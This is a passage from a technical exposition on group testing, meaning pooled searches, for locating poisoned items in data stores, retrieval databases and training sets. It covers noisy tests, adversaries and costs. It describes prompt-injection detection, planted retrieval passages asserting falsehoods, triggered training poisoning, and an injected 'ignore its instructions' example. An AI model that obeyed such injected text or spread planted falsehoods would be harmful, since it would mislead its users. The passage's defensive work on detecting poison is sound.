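Decoding can also become slow, since COMP has to consider every item in the store. Price and Scarlett (2020), in *A Fast Binary Splitting Approach to Non-Adaptive Group Testing*, avoid this by fixing the pools of a halving search in advance. They divide the store into about k groups, then halve them repeatedly down to single items. At each level they assign every group at random to one of Ck tests, where C is a constant. To decode, the searcher starts with the largest groups, discards those whose test was negative, and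 looks only at the halves of those that remain. A group with a poisoned item always tests positive, so the search never discards one. A clean group survives only if it shares a test with a poisoned group, which has a probability of at most 1/C. Each surviving clean group leaves two halves to check, but if C is well above two, the search soon discards all its pieces. The decoding time therefore grows in proportion to k log n rather than n. The method needs more tests than COMP, though the number grows at the same rate.

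### Two to four rounds

A searcher who can wait for results once or twice before testing again needs fewer tests. COMP never misses a poisoned item, so testing every uncleared item individually in a second round makes the answer certain. In the standing example, the total is lowest with about 294 random pools in the first round, which leave about 28 clean items uncleared along with the ten poisoned ones. The second round then takes about 38 tests, bringing the total to about 332. COMP needs 375 tests in one round and can still make mistakes.

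For large stores, Aldridge and colleagues list a rate of 0.53 for two rounds with certainty if k is at most √n, which is about what this example achieves. If a small chance of error is allowed, two rounds are enough to match the counting bound for any k that grows as a power of n below 1, so the limit at n^0.409 no longer applies. The first round produces a list of k suspects that is mostly right. In the second round, the searcher tests each suspect alone and, at the same time, tests the rest of the store with a fixed design that needs few tests, to find the few poisoned items the first round missed.

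The best scheme described takes four rounds to match the counting bound with certainty. The searcher divides the store into many more groups than there are poisoned items and tests each group once. Most positive groups hold exactly one poisoned item, which a fixed set of tests can identify in the second round. Those tests also show which groups hold more than one. The searcher merges these groups and searches them in the last two rounds.

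### If nobody knows k

In a fixed design the searcher must choose the pool size before seeing any results, so a wrong guess of k is more serious than in an adaptive search. COMP tolerates moderate errors, however. By the formula of Aldridge and colleagues, when there are 10 poisoned items, a searcher who plans for 10 needs about 375 tests, one who plans for 20 needs about 456, and one who plans for 5 needs about 510.

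Greatly underestimating the number of poisoned items is much worse than greatly overestimating it. Planning for 100 when there are ten takes about 1,530 tests. But if the searcher plans for ten and there are 100, only about one pool in 38,000 will be negative, and COMP would need more tests than there are items. A searcher who has to fix the pools in advance should therefore plan for the largest plausible number of poisoned items.

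If the searcher doesn't know even an upper limit on k, the tests can try to cover every possible k at once. Bshouty (2026) showed in *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing* that finding any ℓ of the poisoned items this way, with a constant probability of success, requires a number of tests proportional to ℓ log²(n/ℓ), and that this many is also enough.

The proof considers successively doubling values of k. A pool of s items contains sk/n poisoned items on average. The test is almost sure to be negative if this number is far below one, and positive if it is far above one. A pool is therefore informative for only a few of the values of k, and the information it gives, summed over all of them, is a constant number of bits. For each value, the searcher needs about ℓ log(n/k) bits to name ℓ poisoned items. There are about log(n/ℓ) values to cover, so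 the total needed is about ℓ log²(n/ℓ) bits. To show that about this many tests are enough, Bshouty runs a separate design for every doubling guess of k at the same time, along with some tests that estimate k and so indicate which design's result to use.

For a store of a million items, (log₂ n)² is about 400. Finding even one poisoned item with pools fixed in advance, without knowing how many items are poisoned, therefore takes about 400 tests, to within a constant factor. Repeated halving takes at most 21 tests.

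### Certain recovery from fixed pools

The results so far for fixed pools in a single round allow a small chance of failure. To rule that out, the searcher needs a design that works for every possible set of k poisoned items. COMP always succeeds if the design is k-disjunct, meaning that for any k items and any other item, some pool contains the other item and none of the k. Each clean item then appears in at least one negative pool, whichever k items are poisoned.

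A k-disjunct design needs at least (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 pools or as many pools as there are items, whichever is smaller. If some item is in k + 1 or more pools, deleting it and all those pools leaves a (k − 1)-disjunct design, because the deleted item could have been one of the k. Repeating this removes at least k + 1 pools, then k, then k − 1, and so on, which adds up to (k + 1)(k + 2)/2. The process can stop early only if every remaining item is in too few pools. Each of those items must then have a pool to itself, because otherwise one companion from each of its pools would be enough to cover it. There are then at least as many pools as items, so testing the items one by one would take no more tests.

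Aldridge and colleagues cite an improvement of this bound to about 0.864(k + 1)^2. However elaborate the decoding, any fixed design that guarantees success needs a number of tests that grows at least as k^2, until it reaches n. Recovery with a small chance of error needs only on the order of k log n tests, as McMorrow and Scarlett (2025) note in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Group Testing with One-Sided Error Guarantees*.

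For a million items, the figures compare as follows.

| | 10 poisoned | 1,000 poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Counting bound | 178 | 11,402 |
| Hwang's method, certain | 187 | 12,401 |
| Random fixed pools with COMP, small error | about 375 | about 37,600 |
| Disjunct fixed pools, certain | about 4,100 are enough | at least 866,000 |

A disjunct design uses no fewer tests than testing each item individually once about 1,075 items, roughly 0.1% of the store, are poisoned. Adaptive methods reach that limit when about a third of the store is poisoned.

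McMorrow and Scarlett also asked whether allowing only one kind of error reduces the number of tests. Up to k = n^0.409 it makes no difference to the leading term, since exact recovery already matches the counting bound. Beyond that point, a search that may miss a few poisoned items but must not flag clean ones can still match the bound, although the only known method takes an impractical amount of computing. When looking for poison, it is more natural to allow a few clean items to be flagged but no poisoned ones to be missed, and no fixed design can match the bound under that requirement in this range.

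### An attacker who has seen the pools

A disjunct design works for every set of k poisoned items, including one chosen by an attacker who has seen the pools, as in Gilbert and others' interpretation. Other fixed designs have bad placements that such an attacker can look for. In the seven-item store, an attacker who knows the five pools can poison items 2, 4 and 7. The results are the same as if only items 2 and 4 were poisoned, so DD names those two and leaves item 7 in the store. The attack is also feasible on a large scale. With 520 random pools for a million items, each item is in about 47 pools, and a rough count suggests that about five other well-chosen poisoned items are enough to cover all of that item's pools. An attacker with ten poisoned items has nine available to hide the tenth. A closing test of everything that remains would show that a poisoned item was missed, but the searcher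 would still have to find it.

COMP can't miss item 7, because it clears only items that appear in a negative pool. But the attacker can choose poisoned items that together turn nearly every pool positive. COMP then clears few clean items, and the second round, which took 38 single tests in the example above, may take many thousands.

To prevent this, the searcher only has to keep the pools from influencing where the poison goes. They can draw the pools at random after the store has stopped accepting new items, or draw them earlier and keep them secret. Price and Scarlett call the resulting guarantee "for-each", meaning that the random pools identify any given poisoned set with high probability. A "for-all" guarantee requires a single design that works for every set, which a disjunct design provides. With 1,000 poisoned items, keeping the pools secret reduces the number of tests needed from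 at least 866,000 to about 37,600.

If the attacker learns the pools after one search and can still add items, the searcher has to draw new pools for the next search. A program might also assign items to pools by hashing their content, to save storage. The hash must then depend on a secret key, because an attacker who can compute it can adjust an item's content until the item lands in convenient pools.

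Adaptive searches don't need this protection. Hwang's 187 tests are enough for every placement of ten items, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the whole procedure. Such an attacker can at most make the search take all 187.

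## What counts as a test in a learned system, and what does it cost?

Someone searching a learned system can choose between several kinds of test, which differ in the resources they need, in what a positive result shows, and in what the searcher has to know beforehand. The figures so far don't reflect these differences, because they are based on the assumption that every test gives a clear result and needs the same resources.

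### Comparing hashes

The cleanest test is to compare the combined hash from the first section with the hash of the same items in a trusted copy. This test follows the OR rule almost perfectly, and it works even if the searcher hasn't seen the system misbehave. If the trusted copy is on another machine, the two machines only have to exchange hashes. Hwang's method finds ten changed items in a million with at most 187 comparisons.

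A searcher without a full copy can store some hashes before anything goes wrong, but then has to fix the pools in advance. *Indexing Information for Data Forensics* (Goodrich, Atallah and Tamassia, 2005) describes such a scheme for cases like a student altering a grade in a university database. Each hash is computed with a secret key, so an intruder can't produce a matching hash for altered data. The pools follow a disjunct design, so the hashes identify any set of changed items up to a chosen size. By the paper's formula, ten changes in a million items require about 11,000 hashes. About 4,100 are enough in principle, but the paper's list of pools takes up much less storage. The investigator needs to keep only the key, because the scheme hides everything else in how the database arranges its entries, such as their order.

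Storage is cheaper now. A separate 32-byte hash for each of a million items takes up 32 megabytes, and a searcher who can spare that much space doesn't need group testing.

A positive result from a hash comparison shows only that something has changed, and the change may be an ordinary correction. If an item was already poisoned when the searcher made the reference hashes, it passes every comparison, and a newly added item has no reference to compare with. Hashes therefore help against someone who tampers with existing items, but not against someone who submits a poisoned web page for collection.

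### Running a detector on a pool

A detector is a model that recognizes a certain kind of bad item. It needs no trusted copy, but someone has to know what the poison looks like, usually from labelled examples.

An early attempt at pooling a detector's inputs came from Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*. They searched 48,800 images for pictures of firearms, which made up 0.1% of the total. Averaging the pixels of several images worked badly: the network found 92% of the firearms in pools of two and 64% in pools of four. It worked much better to run the first fifth of the network's layers on each image separately, merge the results, and run the remaining layers once for the whole pool. After some further training on pools, the network found all the firearms even with 16 images per pool. (There were only about 49 of them, so a miss rate of a few per cent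 could have gone unnoticed.)

The number of tests was a poor guide to the amount of computation. If the early layers account for a share a of the computation, an image in a pool of M takes a + (1 − a)/M of the computation it takes alone, which never falls below a. The version with the fewest tests needed 5,130, about a tenth as many as individual testing, but it used 31% as much computation as individual testing. Another version, which merged the images in stages, needed 6,726 tests but reduced that figure to 26%.

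The pooled network also raised many false alarms. In a two-stage search with pools of 16, Liang and Zou needed 9,338 tests. The first stage took 3,050, and the other 6,288 were individual tests of the images in the 393 pools flagged as positive. At most about 49 pools can have contained a firearm. The individual tests cleared nearly all of the images in the flagged pools, and the final error rate was lower than with individual testing alone.

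Text is easier to pool, because the searcher can join passages. One kind of detector looks for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a text so that a language model follows them instead of its user's. The searcher tells a small language model to repeat a secret string and ignore the text that follows, then appends the pooled passages. If the reply doesn't contain the string, something in the pool has probably diverted the model.

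*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector of this type with halving. It cuts a suspicious text into segments and uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags. The last segment of that stretch is contaminated, so the method removes it and repeats the search until the remaining text passes. The pools always start at the beginning of the text, like the saved versions in a Git search. The researchers first had to retrain the detector on partial texts, because existing detectors are designed for complete documents and do worse on fragments, which may hold only part of an instruction.

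A positive result here means the pool contains something like an instruction. The detector often misses segments that contain only data for the hidden task, and Jia and colleagues use a separate step to find those. The detector would probably also miss a passage that only states a falsehood, such as one naming Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

### Inclusion and removal tests

The remaining tests start from a failing case, a wrong or harmful output that the searcher has observed and can reproduce, so they don't require any idea of what the poison looks like. Suppose a language model with a retrieval database answers "Tim Cook" when asked who runs OpenAI. In an inclusion test, the searcher asks the question again with only the passages in the pool available, and the test is positive if the wrong answer appears. In a removal test, the searcher asks it with only the pool removed, and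 the test is positive if the wrong answer disappears.

A positive inclusion test shows that the pool is enough to cause the failure, and a positive removal test shows that the failure depends on the pool. Both tests can violate the OR rule. An inclusion test can miss passages that cause the failure only in combination, and a removal test can miss a passage if a duplicate remains in the store.

These tests also can't show that anyone meant harm. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe how Google's AI search summaries once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the model had drawn on a joke from Reddit. Both tests might well identify that comment, but someone would still have to read it to see that it was a joke.

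A failing case reveals only the poison that contributes to it. If five of the ten poisoned passages in the standing example concern OpenAI and the other five concern another company, a search that starts from the Tim Cook answer finds at most the five about OpenAI. The closing test then comes back negative even though half the poison is still in the store. Without a failing case, the searcher can't run these tests.

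The failure must also be repeatable. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the searcher should keep the model version and the prompt fixed and switch the randomness off. With access to the model's probabilities, the searcher can use a finer measure than whether the wrong answer appears. If O is the observed output and p(O | S) is the probability that the model produces it when given the passages S, the inclusion score of a pool A in a store C is

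p(O | A),

and its removal score is

p(O | C) − p(O | C without A).

The scores can reveal a pool that makes the wrong answer more likely without quite producing it. But to use them in a halving search, the searcher has to choose a cut-off above which a score counts as positive. Jia and colleagues tried such scores on injected prompts and found it hard to choose a good cut-off. The scores were also less informative when the injected text spoiled the answer without making the model do what the attacker wanted.

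### Retraining without the pool

Poisoned training examples act through the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Deleting an example from the training set afterwards doesn't change the model, so a removal test means training a new model without the pool and checking whether the failure still occurs. The searcher needs the full training set, the training procedure and a failing case. If the attack takes effect only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, the failing case must include that trigger.

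An inclusion test would mean training a model on the pool alone. If the pool is small, the model may perform too badly to show any recognizable behaviour, good or bad. Either way, each test requires a training run, so retraining is usually the last resort.

### Control runs

Before starting, the searcher should run the failing case twice more, once with the whole store and once with an empty pool. The first run checks whether the failure is repeatable. If the failure also appears in the second run, its cause lies in the model's weights or the prompt, and searching the store won't find it.

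Skipping the empty-pool run can ruin a search by inclusion tests. If the model gives the wrong answer without any passages, every inclusion test is likely to be positive. Binary splitting then always continues with the half it has just tested and ends at a single passage, which may be clean. Repeated halving would eventually flag every passage in the store. A search by removal tests already includes this control, because its first test removes the whole store and a negative result stops the search. But it doesn't include a run with the whole store in place, and if the failure doesn't recur under that condition, every removal test appears positive.

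When a test involves retraining the model, the corresponding control is to retrain it on the complete data, because training is partly random and the failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to the pool.

A passage in the store can also repeat information the model learned in training. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. They compared four methods of context attribution, which score each passage by how much it contributed to an answer. To check the scores, they measured a model's accuracy with no passages, with all of them, with only the top-ranked ones, and with all except those. With one method and their largest model, the three top-ranked passages out of six improved accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three reduced the improvement by only 44%, because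 the other passages could supply much of the same information.

They then trained the models on the source documents for half of the passages and recalculated the scores. The rankings changed considerably, with agreement between old and new of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that training has made it unnecessary. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages the model had been trained on. The best method was right 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The rules for turning scores into guesses were simple, so a better method may exist, but removing a passage can't remove what the model has already learned from it.

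This matters less when the poison is a falsehood the model would never produce by itself, because the empty-pool run then gives a correct answer and later tests are easy to interpret. It matters more when the false claim is a common misconception, or when the attacker's web page is also in the training data.

### Counting what the model reads

In an inclusion test, the model reads every passage in the pool. To find a single poisoned passage among n, a halving search starts with the whole store and then tests a half, a quarter and so on. The model reads

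n + n/2 + n/4 + … < 2n

passages in about log2 n calls. Testing the passages one at a time takes n calls, but the model reads only n passages in total. So halving saves calls without saving any reading. In a store of a million, it takes 21 calls instead of 1,000,000, but the model may read nearly twice as much. (If the searcher has already reproduced the failure with the whole store, the first test is unnecessary, and the reading is about equal.)

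With ten poisoned passages, the amount of reading depends heavily on the method. The table gives the maximum reading for each adaptive method (approximate for Hwang's) and the average for the random pools.

| Method | Calls | Passages read |
|---|---|---|
| Every passage separately | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Dorfman's two stages | about 6,325 | about 1,003,000 |
| Pools of 316, then halving | 3,265 | about 1,006,000 |
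| Repeated halving | 211 | about 21,000,000 |
| Halving within ten parts | 190 | about 3,000,000 |
| Hwang's method | 187 | about 2,300,000 |
| Random fixed pools with COMP | about 375 | about 37,500,000 |

Repeated halving can require the model to process about nine times as much text as Hwang's method, because every round starts again with nearly the whole store. Fixed random pools require it to process even more text, since each passage is in about 37 of them.

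In a removal test, the model reads everything except the pool. With one poisoned passage among a million, the halving search removes half the store, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the model reads about 19 million passages over 20 tests. Removing the passages one at a time means reading almost the whole store a million times, or about 10^12 passages. Halving reduces the reading by a factor of about 50,000, but still requires far more than a search by inclusion tests.

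*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes ways to reduce the computation needed for removal scores. Scoring each of n passages takes n + 1 runs of the model. A language model processes text from left to right, so removing a passage doesn't affect the results for anything before it. Storing and reusing those results avoids about half the computation without changing the scores. The searcher can save more by first removing whole groups, such as paragraphs, and then testing single sentences only within the groups that mattered most. By the paper's formula, keeping the top two groups when 1,000 sentences are split into groups of ten reduces the computation about tenfold.

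They also calculated the scores with a smaller model from the same family. Together, these methods were sometimes more than 300 times faster. But when the small model discarded half of the passages, about a tenth of the important ones were among them. Someone looking for poison may not accept that risk, particularly if an attacker has tailored the poison to the larger model.

Reusing stored results helps even more when every pool starts at the beginning of the text. If the question comes after the passages, the model has to read the store only once. Each test can then start from the stored results, so the first round of halving requires almost no further reading. Once the searcher removes a passage, the model has to process everything after it again.

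### When pooling pays

Suppose that each test has a fixed cost F, however large the pool, and that the model reads a passage at cost c. Testing n passages separately costs n(F + c). A search by inclusion tests has to include practically every clean passage in at least one pool, so it costs at least about nc. Pooling can therefore reduce the cost by a factor of at most

1 + F/c.

If the fixed cost of a test, F, equals the cost of reading one passage, pooling saves at most half. For an ordinary model call, F covers the instructions, the question and the answer, which together may be as long as a few passages, so the saving is modest. The saving becomes very large if a person has to judge each answer, or if each test involves retraining a model or rebuilding an index. Waiting time counts as a fixed cost when tests have to run one after another, but separate tests of single passages can run at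 once.

The best pool size depends on the same ratio. If the searcher divides the store into pools of w passages and searches each positive pool by halving, the search takes at most

n/w + k(⌈log2 w⌉ + 1)

calls, and the model reads at most about n + 2kw passages. Larger pools mean fewer calls and more reading. Ignoring the logarithm, which changes slowly, the total cost is lowest at

w = √(nF/(2kc)).

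In the standing example, a fixed overhead of ten passages per test gives pools of about 700. Hwang's method starts with pools of 65,536, which are far too large at that overhead.

Suppose a reviewer costs one dollar per answer and the model reads 10,000 passages for a dollar. The best pool size is then about 22,000 passages. The search takes up to 205 calls and costs about $350, most of it for the reviewer. Testing every passage separately would cost just over $1,000,000.

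A pool of the best size may not fit in a language model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Windows range from thousands to millions of tokens (short pieces of words), according to Wang and colleagues. At 100 tokens per passage, a million-token window holds about 10,000 passages, less a little room for the question. The search then takes up to 250 calls, not many more than without a limit. With a 5,000-token window, a pool holds only 50 passages, and the search takes about 20,000 calls, nearly all of them for one pass through the store. Pools close to the limit may also be unreliable if one poisoned passage has less effect among thousands of clean ones.

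Removal tests are more restricted, because everything outside the pool has to fit into the context window. They suit a long prompt or a few hundred retrieved passages. For a million passages, the searcher would first have to narrow down the store by other means.

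## What happens when a test gives the wrong answer?

A halving search relies on every result and never rechecks one, so a single wrong result can make it fail. Finding one poisoned item in a million takes 20 tests. If each test is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

A false negative, which is a negative result from a pool that contains poison, makes the searcher discard the half with the poisoned item and continue with the other. If there is only one poisoned item, a false positive also makes the searcher continue with a clean half. Either way, every later pool is clean, so the remaining tests come back negative, barring further errors, and the search ends at a clean item that nobody has tested alone. A long run of negative results is therefore a warning sign, and testing the final item alone a few times will usually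 expose the mistake.

When several items are poisoned, a false negative can also make the closing test miss one. Repeated halving removes the items it has cleared, so a closing test of the remainder leaves out any poisoned item cleared by mistake. If tests can err, the closing test should cover the whole store except the poisoned items already found.

### Repeating each test

The simplest repair is to run each test five times and go with the majority. At a 5% error rate, the majority is wrong only if at least three of the five runs are wrong, which has a probability of

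10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.0012.

Running each test five times and taking the majority result reduces the chance of any error over 20 steps from 64% to about 2.3%, but it takes 100 runs instead of 20. Stopping each step as soon as three results agree gives the same reliability with about 63 runs on average.

Longer searches need more repeats. Hwang's method takes up to 187 tests to find ten poisoned items in a million, and with five runs per test the chance of an error somewhere is still about 20%. Seven runs per test reduce it to 3.6%. Teo and Scarlett (2021), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, give a general rule: if single runs are wrong with probability ρ, a majority vote is wrong with probability at most δ after

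ln(1/δ) / D runs, where D = ½ ln(1/(4ρ(1 − ρ))).

The number of repeats therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. It depends more heavily on the error rate, since D is 0.83 at 5% but only 0.22 at 20%.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. A language model with its randomness switched off will normally give the same answer five times, so the repeats add nothing. Even with randomness on, some pools may mislead the model every time, perhaps because a clean passage is badly worded. If 1% of pools do this, a search of 20 steps goes wrong about 18% of the time, however often each test is repeated. To make the errors more independent, the searcher has to change something between runs, such as the order of the passages, the wording of the question or, in a retraining test, the random seed. Assigning the items to new pools changes the test more than any of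 these.

### Kinds of error

The best way to combine repeated results depends on which errors occur. The most common model in the literature is symmetric noise, in which every result flips with the same probability ρ.

Some tests give false positives but never false negatives. A negative result is then conclusive, so COMP, the rule that clears every item in a negative pool, still never clears a poisoned item. However, it needs more tests, because some pools without poison test positive. According to Aldridge and colleagues, if this happens to a share φ of those pools, the number of tests rises by a factor of 1/(1 − φ), so a 5% false positive rate turns 375 pools into about 395.

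If only false negatives occur, one positive result proves that the pool contains poison, and a majority vote can be less reliable than a single test. Suppose a test misses the poison in a pool 60% of the time. A majority vote over five runs misses it 68% of the time, while accepting any positive result misses it only 8% of the time.

Dilution means a test misses a single poisoned item more often in a larger pool, as happened with Liang and Zou's averaged images. This is a problem for halving because the largest pools come first, when a false negative discards the most items. The searcher can repeat the early tests more often than the later ones, or limit the pool size and run more tests.

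(Aldridge and colleagues use "dilution" for a different model, in which each poisoned item in the pool independently fails to register with probability ϑ. A pool with ℓ poisoned items then tests negative with probability ϑ^ℓ, however many clean items it contains.)

The control runs from the previous section can indicate which model applies. Repeating the empty-pool run 30 times gives an estimate of the false positive rate, and repeating the whole-store run gives an estimate of the false negative rate for the largest possible pool.

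### The capacity of a noisy test

Under symmetric noise, a test yields at most

1 − h(ρ)

bits on average, where h is the binary entropy function from the section on the counting bound. Information theorists call this the capacity. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 at an error rate of 50%, when the results are no better than coin tosses. Dividing the counting bound by the capacity gives a minimum for noisy tests. The table shows the approximate figures.

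| Error rate | Chance that 20 tests are all right | Capacity, in bits per test | Fewest tests for ten poisoned items in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 178 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.92 | 193 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.71 | 249 |
| 11% | 10% | 0.50 | 355 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.28 | 638 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 1,495 |

Allowing a small chance of failure hardly changes the minimum. *Non-adaptive probabilistic group testing with noisy measurements* (2011) gives the bound for a method that fails with probability at most ε as

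T ≥ (1 − ε) k log2(n/k) / (1 − h(ρ)),

and labels it "folklore", for want of an earlier reference that states it explicitly. For one poisoned item in a million, a 5% error rate and the 2.3% failure rate of the majority vote, it comes to 28 tests. The majority vote used 100 runs, or 63 with early stopping, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

### Searches that can go back

A majority vote over repeated tests wastes information because it treats a three-to-two result the same as a five-to-zero result. It also fixes the answer at each step before the next begins, although later results could have revealed a mistake with fewer tests.

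Bayesian updating avoids both problems. The searcher gives each item a probability of being the poisoned one. After each test, they multiply each item's probability by the chance of getting that result if the item were poisoned, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. The next pool should contain items whose probabilities add up to about half. The search stops when one item's probability is high enough.

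Suppose only item 13 in the store of 16 is poisoned, and each test has a 5% error rate. The first test, on items 1–8, gives a false positive. Plain halving then gets negative results for 1–4, for 5–6 and for 7, and returns item 8, which is clean. A searcher who tracks the probabilities would see that item 8 has only a 56% chance of being the poisoned one, and that items 9–16 together have a 24% chance of including it. They test item 8 alone, and the result is negative. Whichever item is poisoned, exactly one of the five results must now be wrong, so all 16 items are equally likely again. The searcher has wasted five tests but hasn't identified a clean item as poisoned.

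Teo and Scarlett describe several versions of this idea. Feige's method treats the halves, quarters and so on as a tree, and moves down it or back up as results come in. Karp and Kleinberg's method adjusts a weight for each item, much like the probabilities above. Ben-Or's method has the best guarantee, an average of log2 n / (1 − h(ρ)) tests plus smaller terms, so its main term equals the capacity limit. Teo and Scarlett used Karp and Kleinberg's method in their experiments. It has weaker guarantees but works very well in practice, while Ben-Or's method has several parameters that make it hard to implement.

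To find several poisoned items, Teo and Scarlett divide the store into k parts, test each part repeatedly, and run a noisy binary search in every part that seems to contain poison. A more refined version allows each binary search a fairly high error rate, then tests the item it returns by itself several more times. This saves tests because only a few items have to be checked to high confidence. The simplest version also did well in the experiments, and these adaptive methods needed far fewer tests than the best designs with fixed pools.

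### Noisy decoding of fixed pools

A searcher who fixes all the pools in advance can't go back to recheck a result, but each item is in many different pools, which serves as repetition. The decoding rule has to allow for errors. Suppose each of the million items is in 60 of about 900 random pools, and half the pools contain no poison. At a 5% error rate, the chance that a poisoned item never appears in a pool that tests negative is only 4.6%, so COMP would clear nearly all of the poisoned items.

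Noisy COMP clears an item only if enough of its pools are negative. In this design, a poisoned item has about 3 negative pools out of 60 and a clean item about 30. If the searcher clears every item with at least 10 negative pools, the chance of any mistake in the whole store is about 2%, by a rough estimate. Without test errors, about 390 pools would give the same confidence, so the 5% error rate a little more than doubles the number of tests.

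The searcher needs to know the error rate to choose noisy COMP's cut-off. The rule also ignores what the results imply about the other items in a pool. In simulations with 500 items, ten of them poisoned, and a 5% error rate, Aldridge and colleagues found that noisy COMP needed the most tests of five decoding rules. Belief propagation, which passes probabilities between items and pools, needed the fewest, but nobody has proved how many tests it needs in general.

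### Where the limits are exact

For some kinds of error, the best known methods match the lower bound. If a share ξ of tests gives no clear result, the searcher can simply repeat them, and Aldridge and colleagues show that the adaptive capacity is exactly 1 − ξ. Adaptive searches can also reach capacity if only false negatives occur at a fixed rate. (Both results assume that the poisoned share of the store shrinks towards zero as the store grows.)

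Under symmetric noise, even fixed pools reach 1 − h(ρ) when k grows as a small enough power of n. For higher powers, two papers have established exactly what the two standard random designs can achieve. No one yet knows whether another fixed design could do better, though Coja-Oghlan and colleagues have settled that question for error-free tests.

Adaptive searches under symmetric noise also have a gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of tests. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* (Scarlett, 2018) describes methods that come close to the lower bound in many cases with only two or three rounds, particularly at low error rates. Noise also imposes a separate requirement when many items are poisoned. If a poisoned item shares all but a few of its pools with other poisoned items, errors may flip the results of those few and make the item look clean. To prevent this for all k poisoned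 items, each must be the only poisoned item in a number of pools proportional to log k, and choosing the pools adaptively doesn't reduce that number. At a 5% error rate, this requirement exceeds the capacity bound only when k is above about n^0.86, or some 137,000 poisoned items in a million.

Below that level, the capacity bound is the best lower bound, but the guarantees for practical methods include an extra term proportional to k log k. That term adds about 4% to the main term when ten items in a million are poisoned and 19% when 1,000 are, according to Teo and Scarlett's formula. It is unknown whether those extra tests are necessary.

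Pool-size dilution is much less well understood, because most of the proofs assume that only the number of poisoned items in a pool affects the result. Aldridge and colleagues mention examples by Furon in which this assumption fails and no method achieves a positive rate.

### Splitting with unreliable tests in practice

Engineers who test machines in simulation have to split inputs with tests of this kind. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) studied two systems in which the same input may fail on one run and pass on the next. One assigns lifts to passengers using a randomized algorithm. The other is a small rover that steers by camera around a simulated track. The researchers wanted to reduce each failing input, such as a full day of lift traffic with up to 6,558 passengers, to a short stretch that still causes the failure.

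The baseline method halves the input and runs each candidate 30 times. Since one input can fail in several ways, it first groups the failures and selects the most frequent group. It then uses statistical tests to check whether the shorter input causes that failure about as often as the original, and in a similar form. If it does, the method cuts further. Otherwise, it restores part of what it removed. The method is slow because running the longest lift simulation 30 times takes about three hours.

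The faster version runs each candidate once. If the failure appears, it cuts the input again immediately. If not, it runs the candidate 30 times, and if the failure still doesn't recur reliably, it goes back to an earlier, longer input. It also checks the final input with 30 runs. Repeating tests mainly after negative results makes sense if a failure rarely appears without its cause.

Valle and colleagues ran three methods ten times on each of six lift inputs and three rover tracks, for a total of 270 runs. The faster version had a lower median time than the baseline in all nine cases, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also cut the inputs down further, significantly in five cases. A third method, which starts from moments when all the lifts are still, helped with one lift input but took about 43 minutes longer than the faster version on another.

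The shortened inputs also reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. On two of the rover tracks, the faster version's inputs reproduced it every time in the median run, and on the third more than 80% of the time. Valle and colleagues suggest that every extra stretch of simulation gives random variation another chance to change the outcome. Some of the improvement may come from selection, because the method rejects cuts that make the failure clearly rarer. Still, if the same holds for poisoned stores, the early tests on large pools need the most repeats.

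The study is better evidence for repeating tests and backtracking than for group testing in general, because its methods only look for a later starting point in a sequence, much as Git searches saved versions. They never pool items from different places.

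## What if poisoned items duplicate one another or act only together?

Repeating tests corrects random errors, but it can't help if the OR rule doesn't hold. Suppose a store contains two poisoned items, A and B, one in each half. If either item alone causes the failure, removing one half doesn't cure it, because the other half still causes it. If the failure needs both items, neither half produces it alone. Tests that remove a half therefore break the OR rule only in the first case, and tests of a half alone break it only in the second.

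### When one of the two tests still works

Let T be the set of poisoned items and P the pool that the searcher tests. If any single item of T causes the failure:

- In an inclusion test, the system runs with only P, so it fails exactly when P contains an item of T. This is the OR rule.
- In a removal test, the system runs without P, so the failure disappears only when P contains all of T.

If the failure needs every item of T:

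- In a removal test, the system runs without P, so the failure disappears exactly when P contains an item of T. This is the OR rule.
- In an inclusion test, the system runs with only P, so it fails only when P contains all of T.

Wang and colleagues describe these situations with terms from cooperative game theory. In an existence game, the model produces the output whenever at least one passage from some set is present. In a unanimity game, it does so only when the whole set is present. In one of their unanimity examples, a planted passage gives Bob's favourite phrase as "Pwned!" and another tells the model to ignore its instructions and output Bob's favourite phrase. Existence games can include innocent passages. If an injected command makes the model output a certain date and a genuine article gives the same date, removing only one of them doesn't change the output.

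Binary splitting with the wrong test can end at a clean item. Suppose items 6 and 13 in the 16-item store are poisoned, and either one alone causes the failure. A searcher using removal tests takes out items 1–8, then 9–12, then 13–14, then 15, putting each group back before removing the next. The failure persists every time, so the search ends at item 16. Inclusion tests also end there if the failure needs both 6 and 13.

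Wang and colleagues inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents. They found 77% to 83% of the affected passages, depending on the dataset, by giving the model each passage alone, but only 13% to 18% by removing each passage in turn. When they planted five poisoned passages per question in a retrieval database, the figures were 76% to 87% and 24% to 34%. These attacks favour inclusion tests because each planted text generally works by itself.

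A searcher who doesn't know which situation applies can find out by running the system on each half. Running it on one half also tests the effect of removing the other, so two runs provide both kinds of test. If the system fails on both halves, each contains a complete cause. If it fails on neither, the cause is spread across them. If it fails on only one, the searcher can continue with that half. Binary splitting normally skips the second run after a negative result. Including it adds at most 20 tests per search in a store of a million, and reveals joint action as soon as a split separates the items.

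### Finding a set that acts together

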